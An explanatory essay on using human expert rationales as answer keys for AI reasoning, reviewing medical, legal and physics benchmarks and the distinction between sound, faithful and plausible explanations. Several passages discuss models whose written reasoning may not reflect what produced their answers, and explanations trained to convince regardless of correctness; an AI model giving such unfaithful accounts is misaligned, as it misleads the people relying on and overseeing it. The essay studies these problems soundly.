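# Can human expert rationales serve as a gold standard for judging AI reasoning?

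## What a human rationale is, and what it could be a standard for

A rationale is the set of reasons someone gives for a judgment, such as a doctor's reasons for a diagnosis or an examiner's reasons for a mark. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also produce rationales. When asked for a diagnosis, they usually give an argument for it. Researchers often judge that argument by comparing it with one that a human expert wrote or approved for the same case, using the expert's argument as an answer key. People want to draw different conclusions from a match, and whether the expert's argument can serve as an answer key depends on which conclusion they want to draw.

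In October 2025, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two discussions of one patient, a 36-year-old man with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Gurpreet Dhaliwal, a San Francisco physician highly regarded as a diagnostician, wrote one, and Dr. CaBot, an AI system from Harvard Medical School, generated the other. Both worked from the same case description and initial images, and neither had access to the other's reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician. Caruso reports in *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case* that the two reasoned differently but reached comparable diagnoses.

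One way to judge CaBot's reasoning is to check whether its argument is medically sound, meaning that the stated findings are in the record and support the diagnosis. A correct diagnosis is not enough to show this, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The journal's editors told readers in a note that nobody had analyzed CaBot's discussion for correctness and that any errors were still in it.

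The reader might instead want to know whether the argument produced the diagnosis. According to *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025), the system first retrieves two similar cases from a library of more than 6,000, as examples of expert reasoning. It then runs up to 25 searches of about 1.6 million abstracts of medical papers, each returning five articles, and uses all this material to develop its list of candidate diagnoses. One of the two retrieved cases could have determined the answer before the model wrote its argument, and the printed discussion might read exactly the same. Dhaliwal's discussion might also read the same if he had recognized the illness on the first page and worked out the argument afterwards.

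A human rationale could also be a standard for whether AI reasoning looks like an expert's. CaBot has an advantage by this standard because its designers wanted its reasoning to look that way and gave it past discussions to imitate.

We can ask whether an AI's reasoning is sound, whether it produced the answer, and whether it resembles an expert's. Comparing it with Dhaliwal's text directly addresses only the last question. Using the comparison to answer the other two requires further assumptions.

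### Rationales as answer keys

*HateXplain* (2020), which introduced a dataset of annotated hate speech, credits the idea of using rationales in this field to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko. In 2007 they had annotators label texts and highlight a span that could support each label. Rationales have since taken more forms. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations and found highlights, free text, and structured explanations such as a chain of facts leading to the answer. One of its examples pairs a sentence about a race dog running on a track with the claim that the dog is running around his yard. The correct label is "contradiction". An annotator can explain that label by highlighting the clashing words or by writing, as one did, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

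Researchers use human rationales to train models and to grade the explanations that models generate. A human rationale used for grading is a reference rationale. Crowd workers supplied many of the datasets in the review, but in medicine specialists tend to provide the rationales. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) uses rationales from cancer specialists who were checking diagnoses that software had extracted from medical reports. When specialists disagreed with the software, they entered the right diagnosis and highlighted the passages supporting it, which produced 99,125 rationales across 89,718 reports.

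Those specialists were explaining why a diagnosis is right, which is a different task from explaining what led them to it. *ER-Test* (2022) describes a common procedure in which annotators receive a text together with its correct label and mark the words that support the label. These annotators have made no judgment of their own to report on. Their justifications may be excellent, but they contain no information about how anybody reached the answer. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe the question behind these datasets as why an input has the label it has, which is a question about the input, not about the annotator's thinking.

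Dhaliwal's discussion is similar in some ways. The journal has published these case conferences since 1923 to teach physicians how other physicians think through hard cases. Buckley and colleagues say the conferences are meant to show "an idealized process of expert reasoning", but real diagnosis often differs from that ideal.

The phrase "gold standard" can hide all this. In AI research it usually means a measure that people treat as correct and check other measures against. Medicine uses it more strictly. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a set of rules for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has a condition. A gold standard would be a reference standard free of error. The case conferences have a decent reference standard for the diagnosis, because the patient's own doctors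 reveal what the illness turned out to be after the expert has finished. They have none for the reasoning, because nobody can then produce a record of what the expert was thinking.

### Sound, faithful and plausible

Researchers evaluate two main kinds of model-written text. A chain of thought is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. A self-explanation is a model's own account, in words or highlights, of why it gave an answer. The terms overlap in use. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), for example, count chains of thought as self-explanations in *From Plausible to Actionable*.

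*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) uses probabilities to distinguish reasoning written before an answer from an explanation written after it. Let x be the question and y the answer. With a chain of thought r, the model first draws r from p(r | x) and then draws the answer from p(y | x, r). The reasoning is part of the input, so it can influence the answer. If the explanation z comes afterwards, the model draws y from p(y | x) and then z from p(z | x, y). The explanation cannot have caused the answer, although it could still correctly describe what did. The notation shows only which text the model had available when it answered, and a chain of thought that was available may still have had no effect.

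*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws on earlier work and argues for keeping plausibility and faithfulness apart. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's prediction. The paper gives the example of a system with an extra component that learns to write explanations from human-written ones. That component will get good at producing what people produce, but nothing in that training ties its output to how the rest of the system decides.

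Herrewijnen and colleagues note that researchers measure plausibility either by asking people to rate explanations or by comparing the explanations with human ones. The two measures can disagree. A physician could find CaBot's discussion convincing even though its reasoning differs from Dhaliwal's.

Faithfulness is harder to assess. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) define it formally for single answers in *FaithCoT-Bench*. A model receives a query q and writes a chain of thought C, a sequence of steps c₁ to c_T, followed by an answer. Some internal process R produces the answer. The task is to decide from q and C whether C reflects R, but they acknowledge that nobody can observe R directly. Their definition treats faithfulness as yes-or-no. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to treat it as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

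The remaining term, soundness, concerns only whether the stated steps are true and support the conclusion, regardless of who or what produced them. Sun's account of how people check chains of thought by hand is similar. Reviewers ask whether each step is correct, whether the steps are coherent and logically ordered, and whether they are enough to justify the answer.

An invented case shows that these properties can occur in many combinations. A clinic note describes a man with pressure behind the breastbone that builds over a few minutes when he climbs stairs and fades when he rests. Nitroglycerin, a drug that widens blood vessels, has also eased it. The note's heading names a cardiology clinic. Four models all correctly answer "angina", which is pain caused by too little blood reaching the heart muscle.

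| Reason the model writes | What produced its answer | Sound? | Faithful? | Like an expert's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exertion brings the pain on and rest relieves it | The clinic's name in the heading | Yes | No | Yes |
| The note comes from a cardiology clinic | The clinic's name in the heading | No | Yes | No |
| Nitroglycerin relieved the pain | The clinic's name in the heading | No | No | Yes |
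| Most past patients with this age, sex and set of symptoms had angina | The same statistics | Yes | Yes | No |

The model that cites exertion and rest gives a reason any cardiologist would accept, but it would also have diagnosed angina in a man with heartburn at the same clinic, because its diagnosis depends on the clinic. The model that cites the clinic is useless as a diagnostician, but its explanation is accurate and would help a developer find the fault.

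Relief with nitroglycerin does not show that chest pain comes from the heart, because spasm of the esophagus can ease with nitroglycerin too. Yet this step does appear in expert reasoning. *Chest pain score*, a study of diagnostic accuracy, describes a classification from the 1980s, still in use with minor changes, that counts prompt relief after rest or nitrates as one of three typical features of heart pain. If a key contained this step, the model would get credit for a reason that is weak and had nothing to do with its answer.

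The model with the statistics would score badly if rationales were graded by their resemblance to those of cardiologists, who do not usually write that way, even though its argument is sound and based on what it actually used.

Published evaluations can treat these properties as one in a single sentence. *MedGuideX* (2026), which presents a medical model trained on clinical guidelines, aims to assess "whether a model reaches its answer through clinically sound reasoning". This combines a claim about what produced the answer ("reaches") with a claim about the quality of the argument ("sound"). The paper then uses two measures. One is the share of steps in a clinician's reference rationale that also appear in the model's text, which measures resemblance. For the other, a physician compares rationales directly. Resemblance may be decent evidence for either claim, but using it that way requires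 a justification.

### What a match would have to assume

Take the more ambitious claim, that a match with an expert shows how the model reasons. Four things are in play: the reasons the expert wrote, the basis on which the expert actually judged, the reasons the model wrote, and the basis on which the model actually answered. The comparison measures how close the two written texts are. The conclusion is about whether the model's text states the model's basis. Neither basis appears anywhere in the measurement, so three assumptions have to carry the argument across:

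- The expert's rationale reports what moved the expert.
- Competent experts share that basis, so that it is the way to reach this answer and not one person's habit.
- A model that writes the same reasons used them.

If models always used the reasons they write, one could learn the basis for a model's diagnosis from its own text, with little need for an expert's. The expert's text seems to serve as indirect evidence of how the model reached its diagnosis. This use assumes that there is one competent way to get from the record to the diagnosis and that the expert's text describes it. If the model reaches the same diagnosis and describes the same way of getting there, it presumably went that way. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, identifies much the same premise in its catalogue of evaluation methods. It says that comparing explanations with a dataset's answer key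 assumes that accurate predictions imply alignment with the intended rationale.

The argument assumes that experts write down the reasons that moved them. If they don't, the text the model matched does not describe the competent way of judging. The argument also assumes that there is only one competent way, because if there are several, a correct answer doesn't point to any one of them. Finally, it assumes that a model that writes what experts write has learned to judge as they do. Even if experts report their reasons perfectly and all agree, the model might have learned only what they write. CaBot, for example, starts with two expert discussions as examples, so its prose may resemble an expert's because it imitates them. All three assumptions are factual claims that people can test on experts and on models.

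A claim of soundness requires much less, only that the expert's reasons be correct and that the answer key cover the valid routes to the answer. How the expert reached the answer doesn't matter. A mathematician may guess a theorem from a loose analogy and find the proof a month later, and that proof is still just as good a key for marking other proofs. Similarly, Dhaliwal could have known the diagnosis at a glance and still have written a discussion that is right at every step.

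The two conditions protect against different mistakes. If the key contains an error, a model gains credit by repeating it, as with the nitroglycerin. If the key is correct but contains only one of several valid lines of reasoning, a close match still counts in the model's favor, but a mismatch is only weak evidence against it. If CaBot were marked against Dhaliwal's text alone, it would lose points wherever it diverged from him, whether its step was bad or was a good one he didn't need to take.

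## How AI reasoning is scored against expert rationales

How much a model's score drops when it departs from an expert's argument depends on the scoring method. Researchers mainly compare highlighted words, measure how similar the two written explanations are, count how many of the expert's steps the model also gives, or grade the model's steps one at a time.

### Overlap with highlighted words

Suppose the clinic note about the man with chest pain contains this sentence: "Pressure behind the breastbone builds when he climbs stairs and fades with rest." A cardiologist highlights six words as grounds for angina: "builds", "climbs", "stairs", "fades", "with" and "rest". A model highlights five: "pressure", "breastbone", "climbs", "stairs" and "rest". Three words appear in both selections. If H is the set of words the human marked and M the set the model marked, the usual scores are:

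- Precision = |H ∩ M| / |M| = 3/5 = 0.60, the share of the model's words that the human also marked.
- Recall = |H ∩ M| / |H| = 3/6 = 0.50, the share of the human's words that the model found.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.55, an average that stays low if either part is low.
- Intersection-over-union = |H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M| = 3/8 = 0.375, the shared words divided by all the words that either of them marked.

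DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) combined seven datasets with human highlights into one benchmark, *ERASER*, and scored several systems this way. They thought exact matching was too harsh, because one extra word spoils a match but usually doesn't change the meaning, so they counted a highlighted span as correct if its intersection-over-union with a human span was above 0.5. If we treat each selection in the example as one span, the model scores zero, although it found the stairs and the rest.

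Scores varied a lot between tasks. In one design, a first component picks out passages and a second answers from those passages alone. Its selections matched human highlights with a word-level F1 of 0.81 when checking factual claims against source texts, but 0.13 on yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. Better agreement with people did not reliably bring better answers. On common-sense questions, this design matched human highlights more closely than a competing design (0.52 against 0.33) but answered fewer questions correctly (34% against 48%).

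The rival model also classified film reviews as positive or negative. It scored 0.91 on classification, but its highlights matched the human ones at only 0.29. Its highlights were still faithful, because its second component received only the highlighted words and classified the reviews from them.

DeYoung and colleagues say that agreement with human rationales measures plausibility and does not establish what the model relied on. They added separate tests that erase words to examine what the model relied on. Agreement scores are also of little use for judging whether reasoning is sound, because a set of highlighted words is not an argument and at best points to relevant evidence.

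Human rationales are often incomplete, even as a guide to relevant evidence. Annotators may stop once they have marked enough words to support a label, and a model that highlights other good evidence then loses precision. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP*, had annotators sort their highlights into sets, each sufficient by itself to support the label. The English sentiment texts averaged 2.1 such sets. A language model classified 92.4% of these texts correctly from the highlights alone, against 93.8% from the full text. This shows that the highlighted words can support the answer, but not which words a model uses when it has the whole text.

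### Similarity to a written explanation

Free-text explanations are harder to compare because two people can give the same reason in different words. BLEU and ROUGE-L, scores from machine translation and summarization, measure shared wording. BLEU counts short runs of words that appear in both texts. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order.

Scores based on shared wording can rank a wrong rationale above a correct one. Suppose the cardiologist writes "Rest relieves the pain." The sentence "Rest never relieves the pain" means the opposite but contains all four of those words, so its word-level F1 is 0.89. "The discomfort stops when he sits down" agrees with the cardiologist but shares only "the" and scores 0.18. Newer scores such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of the words, which gives credit for synonyms, but they still don't compare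 the logic that connects the words.

*Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared five scores of this kind with ratings by medical experts. The correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect correlation and 0 none. The BERTScores of the twelve models tested fell in a narrow range, from 0.55 to 0.63, and the highest went to Med42-70B, the model whose reasoning the experts rated lowest.

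Researchers have used these scores to assess the quality of medical reasoning. What they get is resemblance, and mostly resemblance of wording.

### Recall of an expert's steps

Zhou and colleagues proposed splitting the expert's rationale into steps and having a second language model look for each one in the first model's reasoning. Their benchmark, MedThink-Bench, has 500 questions that the team picked from ten existing medical datasets because answering them takes several steps of reasoning. Ten medical experts worked on the benchmark. For each question, two physicians independently wrote out the steps, and a third settled disagreements.

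The judge model, GPT-4o-mini, receives the question, the tested model's rationale and the expert steps, and marks whether the rationale supports each step. The score for a question is the fraction of expert steps marked as supported, and the benchmark score is the average over all questions.

These scores correlated 0.68 to 0.87 with expert ratings. The team also tried a judge that did not have the expert steps and had to estimate how many steps a question needed and how many the rationale covered. Its scores correlated 0.01 to 0.27 with the expert ratings.

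The model acting as judge has to be reasonably capable. Seven larger models scored the same rationales at 0.52 to 0.55 on average, while three small models scored them much higher, at 0.70 to 0.89.

One of the published cases shows how a wrong answer can earn most of the points. A 62-year-old man has been in hospital for a week after a stroke when he develops a fever and a cough that brings up pus. A chest X-ray shows a new patch of infection. The question asks for the most likely microorganism, and the key gives *Staphylococcus aureus*. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, answered *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. The experts had written three steps:

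1. The white blood cell count, the share of neutrophils and the fever suggest a bacterial infection.
2. New fever, cough and X-ray changes a week after admission suggest pneumonia caught in hospital.
3. In early-onset cases without a ventilator, *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause.

The model covered the first two steps and received 2 out of 3. That seems fair as partial credit for medical knowledge, but the formula gives every step the same weight. The first step rules nothing out because all five answer options are bacteria, and the missing step is the one that determines the answer. The model also received the point for a step in which it called a white cell count of 8,900 "slightly elevated", although that is well within the normal adult range.

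MedGemma-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, scored highest on the same formula, at 0.769. It beat DeepSeek-R1, which scored 0.727, and OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model at the time. Yet o3 answered 69.2% of the questions correctly, and MedGemma 38.4%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that smaller models can surpass larger ones in medical reasoning. They explain the gap between reasoning scores and accuracy by noting that wrong answers can come with partly correct reasoning, that right answers can come with flawed reasoning, and that some models may have seen the answers in training.

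I<br>would add a duller explanation.

The score counts only the reasons a model writes down, and o3 does much of its reasoning in text users never see. On BLEURT, another similarity score, MedGemma's rationales were the closest to the experts' and o3's were the furthest. A model that answers correctly but explains its answer briefly or unusually will score badly. So the ranking shows which models write out the steps that physicians wrote, but it is weak evidence of which models reason better.

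### What agreement with expert raters validates

In this study, expert raters checked whether each annotated necessary step was present in the rationale, and the human score was the fraction of those steps present. The judge model did the same task with the same list. The 0.87 correlation between its scores and the expert ratings is therefore evidence that the model can check for listed steps much as experts do, but it doesn't prove that the score measures good reasoning.

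The correlation therefore shows that a cheap model can check for a physician's steps about as well as physicians can, but not that the steps are correct. The pneumonia key, for instance, relies on a fact about early-onset cases, but this patient had been in hospital for a week, and clinicians usually call pneumonia late-onset from about the fifth day. Raters and the judge only check whether the step is present, so their agreement would not reveal this problem.

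The poor result for the judge without a key needs similar care. That judge made its own list of necessary steps, while the human raters used the experts' list, so some disagreement was likely whichever list was better. Still, it does seem to have been a bad judge, since it scored all twelve models between 0.82 and 0.91, while the experts' scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76.

In a stronger test, physicians would read the model's argument without seeing the key and judge whether each claim is true and supports the conclusion. If models with high recall also did well on this test, that would be some evidence that recall measures soundness.

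### Case reports as answer keys

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, took their keys from reasoning that physicians had already published. They used a language model to turn case reports into 14,489 diagnostic questions, each with a list of the reasons the report gives. For case i, let Rᵢ be the reasons in the report and Tᵢ the reasons in the model's reasoning. Over N cases, the score they call reasoning recall is:

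Reasoning recall = (1/N) × Σ |Rᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / |Rᵢ|

Precision is not scored because a case report may not list every good reason, so an extra reason in the model's text is not necessarily a mistake. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 64.2%.

The language model was asked to extract reasons that clinicians had written, which weakens Zhou and colleagues' objection that AI-generated reasoning makes a doubtful answer key. Four physicians reviewed 100 cases and found the extracted steps faithful to the report and clinically relevant 93% of the time. In a separate check, a physician agreed with 84 of the judge model's 89 decisions about whether a reason was present.

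One of the paper's examples illustrates a drawback of leaving out precision. A patient developed psychosis after a liver transplant for Wilson disease, which causes copper to build up in the body. In the report, clinicians diagnosed schizophrenia after excluding three other causes: a return of the copper buildup, poisoning by the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus, and other illness or drug use. Llama-3.1-8B gave one of these reasons and diagnosed psychosis caused by the transplant. After training on the dataset, the model gave all three reasons, diagnosed schizophrenia and got full marks.

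But the trained model also used low tacrolimus levels to rule out liver rejection from missed medication. This step is backwards, since missed medication would produce low levels, but the error does not lower the recall score.

Longer reasoning also has an advantage, since a model that mentions more possibilities will match more of the listed ones. Across models, recall correlated 0.79 with reasoning length and 0.71 with diagnostic accuracy. Longer reasoning may be better, but the score can't distinguish better reasoning from reasoning that just mentions more possibilities.

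Wu and colleagues criticize accuracy tests for overlooking the "quality and faithfulness" of clinical reasoning, which suggests that recall will measure both. In their limitations section, they rightly make a more modest claim, that the score measures adherence to observed patterns of clinical reasoning and is not "an absolute, single gold standard". They did not score o3 because the full reasoning behind its diagnoses was unavailable.

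*MedGuideX* applies the same measure to a 9-billion-parameter model trained on clinical guidelines rewritten as decision rules. The model's recall was 62.77%, against 50.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.0, but GPT-5.0 diagnosed more of the cases correctly (54.96% against 41.36%). The smaller model had not trained on the benchmark's case reports, so copying them does not explain its higher recall.

The paper then comes close to the stronger test. It takes 30 cases that both models diagnosed correctly and shows physicians the two rationales without saying which model wrote which. Two practicing physicians judged 20 cases each. Leaving out ties, they preferred the small model's rationale as follows:

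| What the physicians compared | Preferred the small model |
|---|---|
| Grounding in the case evidence | 85.00% |
| Validity of the reasoning | 79.31% |
| Completeness | 92.31% |
| Clarity | 51.52% |
| Overall | 76.86% |

The validity result matters most for soundness, and it agrees with the recall result. But it rests on few judgments, since at most 40 were available and 79.31% must therefore be 23 out of 29. It also covers only one pair of models, and only cases where both had the right diagnosis. *MedGuideX* calls the first row "faithfulness", but the physicians were checking whether the rationale stuck to the patient's record. They could not tell whether the rationale had produced the diagnosis.

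### Marks for each step

Recall doesn't measure anything else the model wrote. Several benchmarks from 2026 in physics, engineering and law instead score the model's own steps.

*PhysElite* (2026), a set of olympiad-level physics problems, departs furthest from the expert's text in its scoring. Graders break the model's solution into steps and give each one 1 point if it is correct, 0.5 if the idea is right but the execution contains a mistake, and 0 if it is wrong or irrelevant. They do not require the steps to follow the reference solution, because physics problems often have several valid solutions. This method scores soundness directly, so an unusual but correct derivation can get full marks. However, the grader has to understand the physics, while a recall judge only has to find a match with the expert's text.

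Most benchmarks give the grader a reference to compare the AI's reasoning against. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) has a judge compare a solution with the correct one and give up to 10 points for each of eight standard steps, such as stating assumptions and choosing equations. *Scientific Logicality Enriched Methodology for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives its graders a list of the key links that a physics argument should contain. Such scores reflect both how sound the reasoning is and how closely it resembles the reference, since a correct solution that takes another route may lack some of the links.

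In law, the order of steps can also matter. *PLawBench* (2026) awards points for some steps only if they come in a set order, whatever the final conclusion. *BenGER* (2026) follows German law examiners' marking, with separate scores for finding the issues and for applying the rules to the facts.

*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reference answer with a rubric, a checklist of things a good answer should or should not contain. Legal experts wrote 12,337 criteria for 649 questions on Chinese law, 4,151 of them about reasoning and logic. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, so an answer can lose marks for saying something false. A judge model decides which criteria the answer meets, and the score is the sum of their points divided by the maximum positive total.

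In one example, a car is security for three debts. A mechanic is holding it for an unpaid repair bill, one lender has a registered mortgage on it, and another took possession of it later as a pledge. The model correctly put the mechanic first, the mortgage second and the pledge third. It earned 8 points for the mechanic's priority, 8 for placing the mortgage before the pledge and 10 for the final order, but none on the criteria that required citing particular articles of the Civil Code. The lack of citations doesn't make the argument unsound, though a lawyer might well want them.

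The judge agreed with legal experts on 79.36% of criteria. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.589 (1 is perfect agreement). To find faulty rubrics, the team also compared the scores of three models of different sizes and flagged a question when a smaller model clearly outscored a larger one. Experts reviewed every repair. Still, this procedure partly builds in the expectation that larger models give better answers, which a benchmark's results should be able to contradict.

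Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, used real judgments as their reference. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and had it argue and predict the outcome. Three senior law students compared its argument with the Court's on four steps:

- whether the state interfered with expression
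- whether the law allowed the interference
- whether it had a legitimate aim
- whether it was necessary in a democratic society

The model covered almost every step, and its average thoroughness scores ranged from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, depending on the prompt. These scores were essentially unrelated to whether it predicted the outcome correctly (r = 0.08). Its predictions were right 77% to 82% of the time, compared with 77% for always guessing "violation".

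The study also scored the overlap between the facts cited by the model and the Court, with an F1 of 0.51 to 0.53. The model found most of the paragraphs the Court relied on but cited about 21 per case to the Court's 13, so the low score reflects over-citing more than missed evidence. In one Turkish case, the model disagreed with the Court about whether the interference was lawful. The Court had relied on neither party disputing its lawfulness, but the model never received that information. A marker comparing the two texts would attribute the disagreement to reasoning, even though it came partly from a difference in evidence.

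Model judges did much worse here than in MedThink-Bench. Their thoroughness marks correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' marks, even though the judges had the Court's reasoning to refer to. This is partly because the students' marks bunched near the top of the scale, which left little variation to correlate with. The judges also had a harder task, since soundness depends on how well someone carried out a reasoning step, which is more difficult to judge than whether the step appears in the text.

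Raina and colleagues do not claim that their marks show how the model decided. OpenAI billed them for an average of about 1,700 to 3,550 tokens of hidden reasoning per case, depending on the prompt, but returned almost none of it. They treat that reasoning like a student's rough notes and warn that a fluent argument does not guarantee that its stated reasons produced the decision. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning in *AI Consilium*, which calibrated a judge model on physicians' ratings of 110 cases before using it on 190 others. We can judge whether an argument is good by marking its steps, but not whether the model used it.

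### The practical case

The best argument for scoring AI reasoning is that correct final answers can hide bad reasoning. Wu and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis for incorrect reasons in up to a third of clinical scenarios. A test that checks only the diagnosis would pass all of these answers. But a physician who reads the flawed reasoning might order the wrong test or overlook a risk, even if that reasoning isn't what produced the diagnosis.

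Developers can also use step scores to find where a model fails. When the prompt did not spell out the steps, GPT-5.4 skipped the question of lawfulness in about a tenth of its answers, a problem that was not visible in the accuracy figures. An expert-written prompt nearly eliminated it.

Human evaluation in MedThink-Bench took an average of 3,708 minutes, or about 62 hours, while a judge model given the expert steps took about five minutes. Writing the key is the expensive part. Chen and colleagues spent about $154,000 on theirs, paying each expert $44 to $74 per question, whereas having an expert score answers against a finished rubric cost about $1.50 per question. Developers can reuse a key for every new model, but any mistakes in it are reused too. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that scores on one physics benchmark rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after experts corrected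 errors in the materials and grading.

Expert reasons may be worth collecting even if they are an imperfect measure of AI reasoning. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning from case reports, its first-attempt accuracy rose from 16.1% to 27.8%. On cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which were not in the training data, it rose from 7.0% to 16.9%. The training texts included the diagnoses as well as the reasons, so it is unclear how much the reasons contributed. The model's reasoning recall rose only slightly, from 45.1% to 48.5%.

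## Conceptual arguments over agreement with humans as a standard

Some researchers argue that agreement with experts could never show how a model reached its answer, however good the experts are. The best reply is to accept this and defend experts' reasons as a standard for good argument instead.

### The case against

Jacovi and Goldberg advise researchers to keep human judgment out of tests of faithfulness. They argue that people can't recognize a faithful explanation by reading it, because they would need to know how the model works, and anyone who knew that wouldn't need the explanation. They also want explanations of a model's wrong answers, which human answer keys are badly suited to judge. If the note about the man with chest pain also mentioned antacids, and a model diagnosed heartburn because of them, "He takes antacids" would be a faithful explanation but would score zero against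 a cardiologist's reasons for angina.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds that the human knowledge behind such a key is independent of the model. Put together, the argument runs:

1. An explanation is faithful if it states what produced the model's answer.
2. The expert wrote the reference rationale without examining the model, so it contains no information about what produced the model's answer.
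3. Two models can write the same explanation but reach their answers in different ways.
4. Both get the same score for agreement with the expert, although the explanation may be faithful for only one of them.
5. So the score does not measure faithfulness.

This argument seems right, but it proves less than some of its supporters claim. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* concludes that metrics focused on plausibility give no useful information about a model's inner mechanism. That doesn't follow, because an indirect sign can still be evidence, as a wet umbrella is evidence of rain. If models that give the same reasons as experts usually rely on those reasons, a match is decent evidence of faithfulness. Comparing more model explanations with more expert rationales wouldn't show whether they usually do, so that would need a different kind of test.

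### Training explanations to convince

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue in *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility* that plausibility is a harmful target. People take a colleague's convincing reason as a sign that her conclusion is right, and they do the same with machines. But when developers train a model to give explanations that resemble human ones, those explanations become convincing whether or not the model's answer is right.

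Suppose a model diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, and doctors find its explanation convincing in 72 of the 80 correct cases and 4 of the 20 wrong ones. A doctor who finds an explanation convincing can be about 95% confident in the diagnosis (72/76), and one who doesn't can be only 33% confident (8/24). The developers then train the explanations until doctors find all 100 convincing. The share of convincing explanations rises from 76% to 100%, but a doctor who reads one can now be only 80% confident in the diagnosis, the same as without reading it.

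Jin and colleagues expect users who notice convincing explanations for wrong answers to stop trusting the model, even when it is right. They expect users who don't notice to trust it too much. Doctor and model together would then do no better than the model alone, because the doctor couldn't tell which answers to reject.

Keeping explanations faithful solves only part of this problem. If developers keep a model's explanations faithful while pushing them toward human ones, they also push the model to decide for human reasons, which may make it less accurate.

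In an earlier study by the same group, neurosurgeons assessed an AI system that graded brain tumors and highlighted the image regions behind each grade. The neurosurgeons preferred highlights that missed some expected regions over highlights that included unexpected ones, which confused them. An unexpected region could be a mistake or a real sign that nobody has studied yet, but an agreement score penalizes it either way.

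Jin and colleagues suggest that AI should explain itself in human "language" without having to use people's exact "words". *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists alignment with human expectations as a goal for a common reason, that it helps people accept and interpret explanations. But a readable explanation in human "language" can provide much of that help even if its content differs from what an expert would say.

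They still see a use for agreement with human rationales. They would have developers maximize the correlation between an explanation's plausibility and the answer's correctness, so that explanations look less plausible when the answer is wrong. By that measure, the model in the example was better before the extra training.

### Different routes to the same answer

One person adds 47 and 38 by carrying the one. Another adds 50 and 38, then subtracts 3. Both get 85, and both methods work for any pair of numbers, but a marker whose key contains only the carrying method would fail the second person. A program that looked up the answer in a memorized table could print the carrying method beside it and get full marks.

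So a mismatch with human reasoning doesn't show that a model made an error, nor does a match show that it used the same process. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) also use addition as their example in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a model lacks real competence because it solves a problem differently from people. They care whether the method generalizes. We could expose the lookup table by trying numbers that aren't in it, without any comparison to human arithmetic.

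They argue that human thought is a fine place to start looking, but that resemblance to it shouldn't be a requirement. This is their reply to the objection that human thought is the right standard because it is the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and because models learned from human text. An expert's rationale could likewise be a good source of guesses about what a model might be using, which researchers can then test.

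*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argues that when a model's responses resemble human data, that is some evidence that the model captures something about the human mechanism, but it would be a fallacy to assume that the two mechanisms are equivalent.

*Towards Transparent AI* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that when an explanation looks unreasonable, the problem may lie in the method that generated it. A low score for agreement with human rationales therefore may not reflect a flaw in the model.

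### What human explanations describe

Even someone who wanted to compare a model's process with an expert's would need expert explanations that describe a process. Many don't. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, sorts the explanations in language datasets into three kinds:

- **Evidence** points to the relevant parts of the text. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, it might be two sentences from an article.
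- **A proximal mechanism** gives some of the steps from text to answer. "It" refers to the album, and "on July 1, 1997" says when the release happened, so the claim is true.
- **A procedure** is a rule that anyone can apply. If the words "and his wife" stand between two names, the two people are married.

Evidence, such as a set of highlighted words, cannot describe a decision process, even if the annotator has perfect self-knowledge, because it doesn't show how it leads to the answer. A procedure describes a decision process only if somebody followed it, and people probably don't search for a three-word string when they read about a married couple. A proximal mechanism comes closest, but it leaves out steps; the album example, for instance, never states that 1997 is a year.

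Tan also doubts that people can always supply a mechanism when researchers ask for one. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why it does. In one dataset, an annotator had to explain why a sentence about men who appear to be at a gay pride festival implies that men are attending a festival, and wrote, "The men are attending the festival."

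Human rationales also depend on the instructions annotators receive. For film reviews, one research team asked annotators for the most important words that would tell someone to see the film, while another asked for all words reflecting the sentiment. A model that highlights every word of praise could score well against one set of rationales and badly against the other, even though it classifies the reviews in the same way.

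Human explanations have an even weaker claim to being a gold standard in what Tan calls discovery tasks, where the correct answer, such as the effect of a medical treatment, depends on the world and not on human judgment. In these tasks, a model may find a pattern that no expert knows about, so no expert's rationale could have included it.

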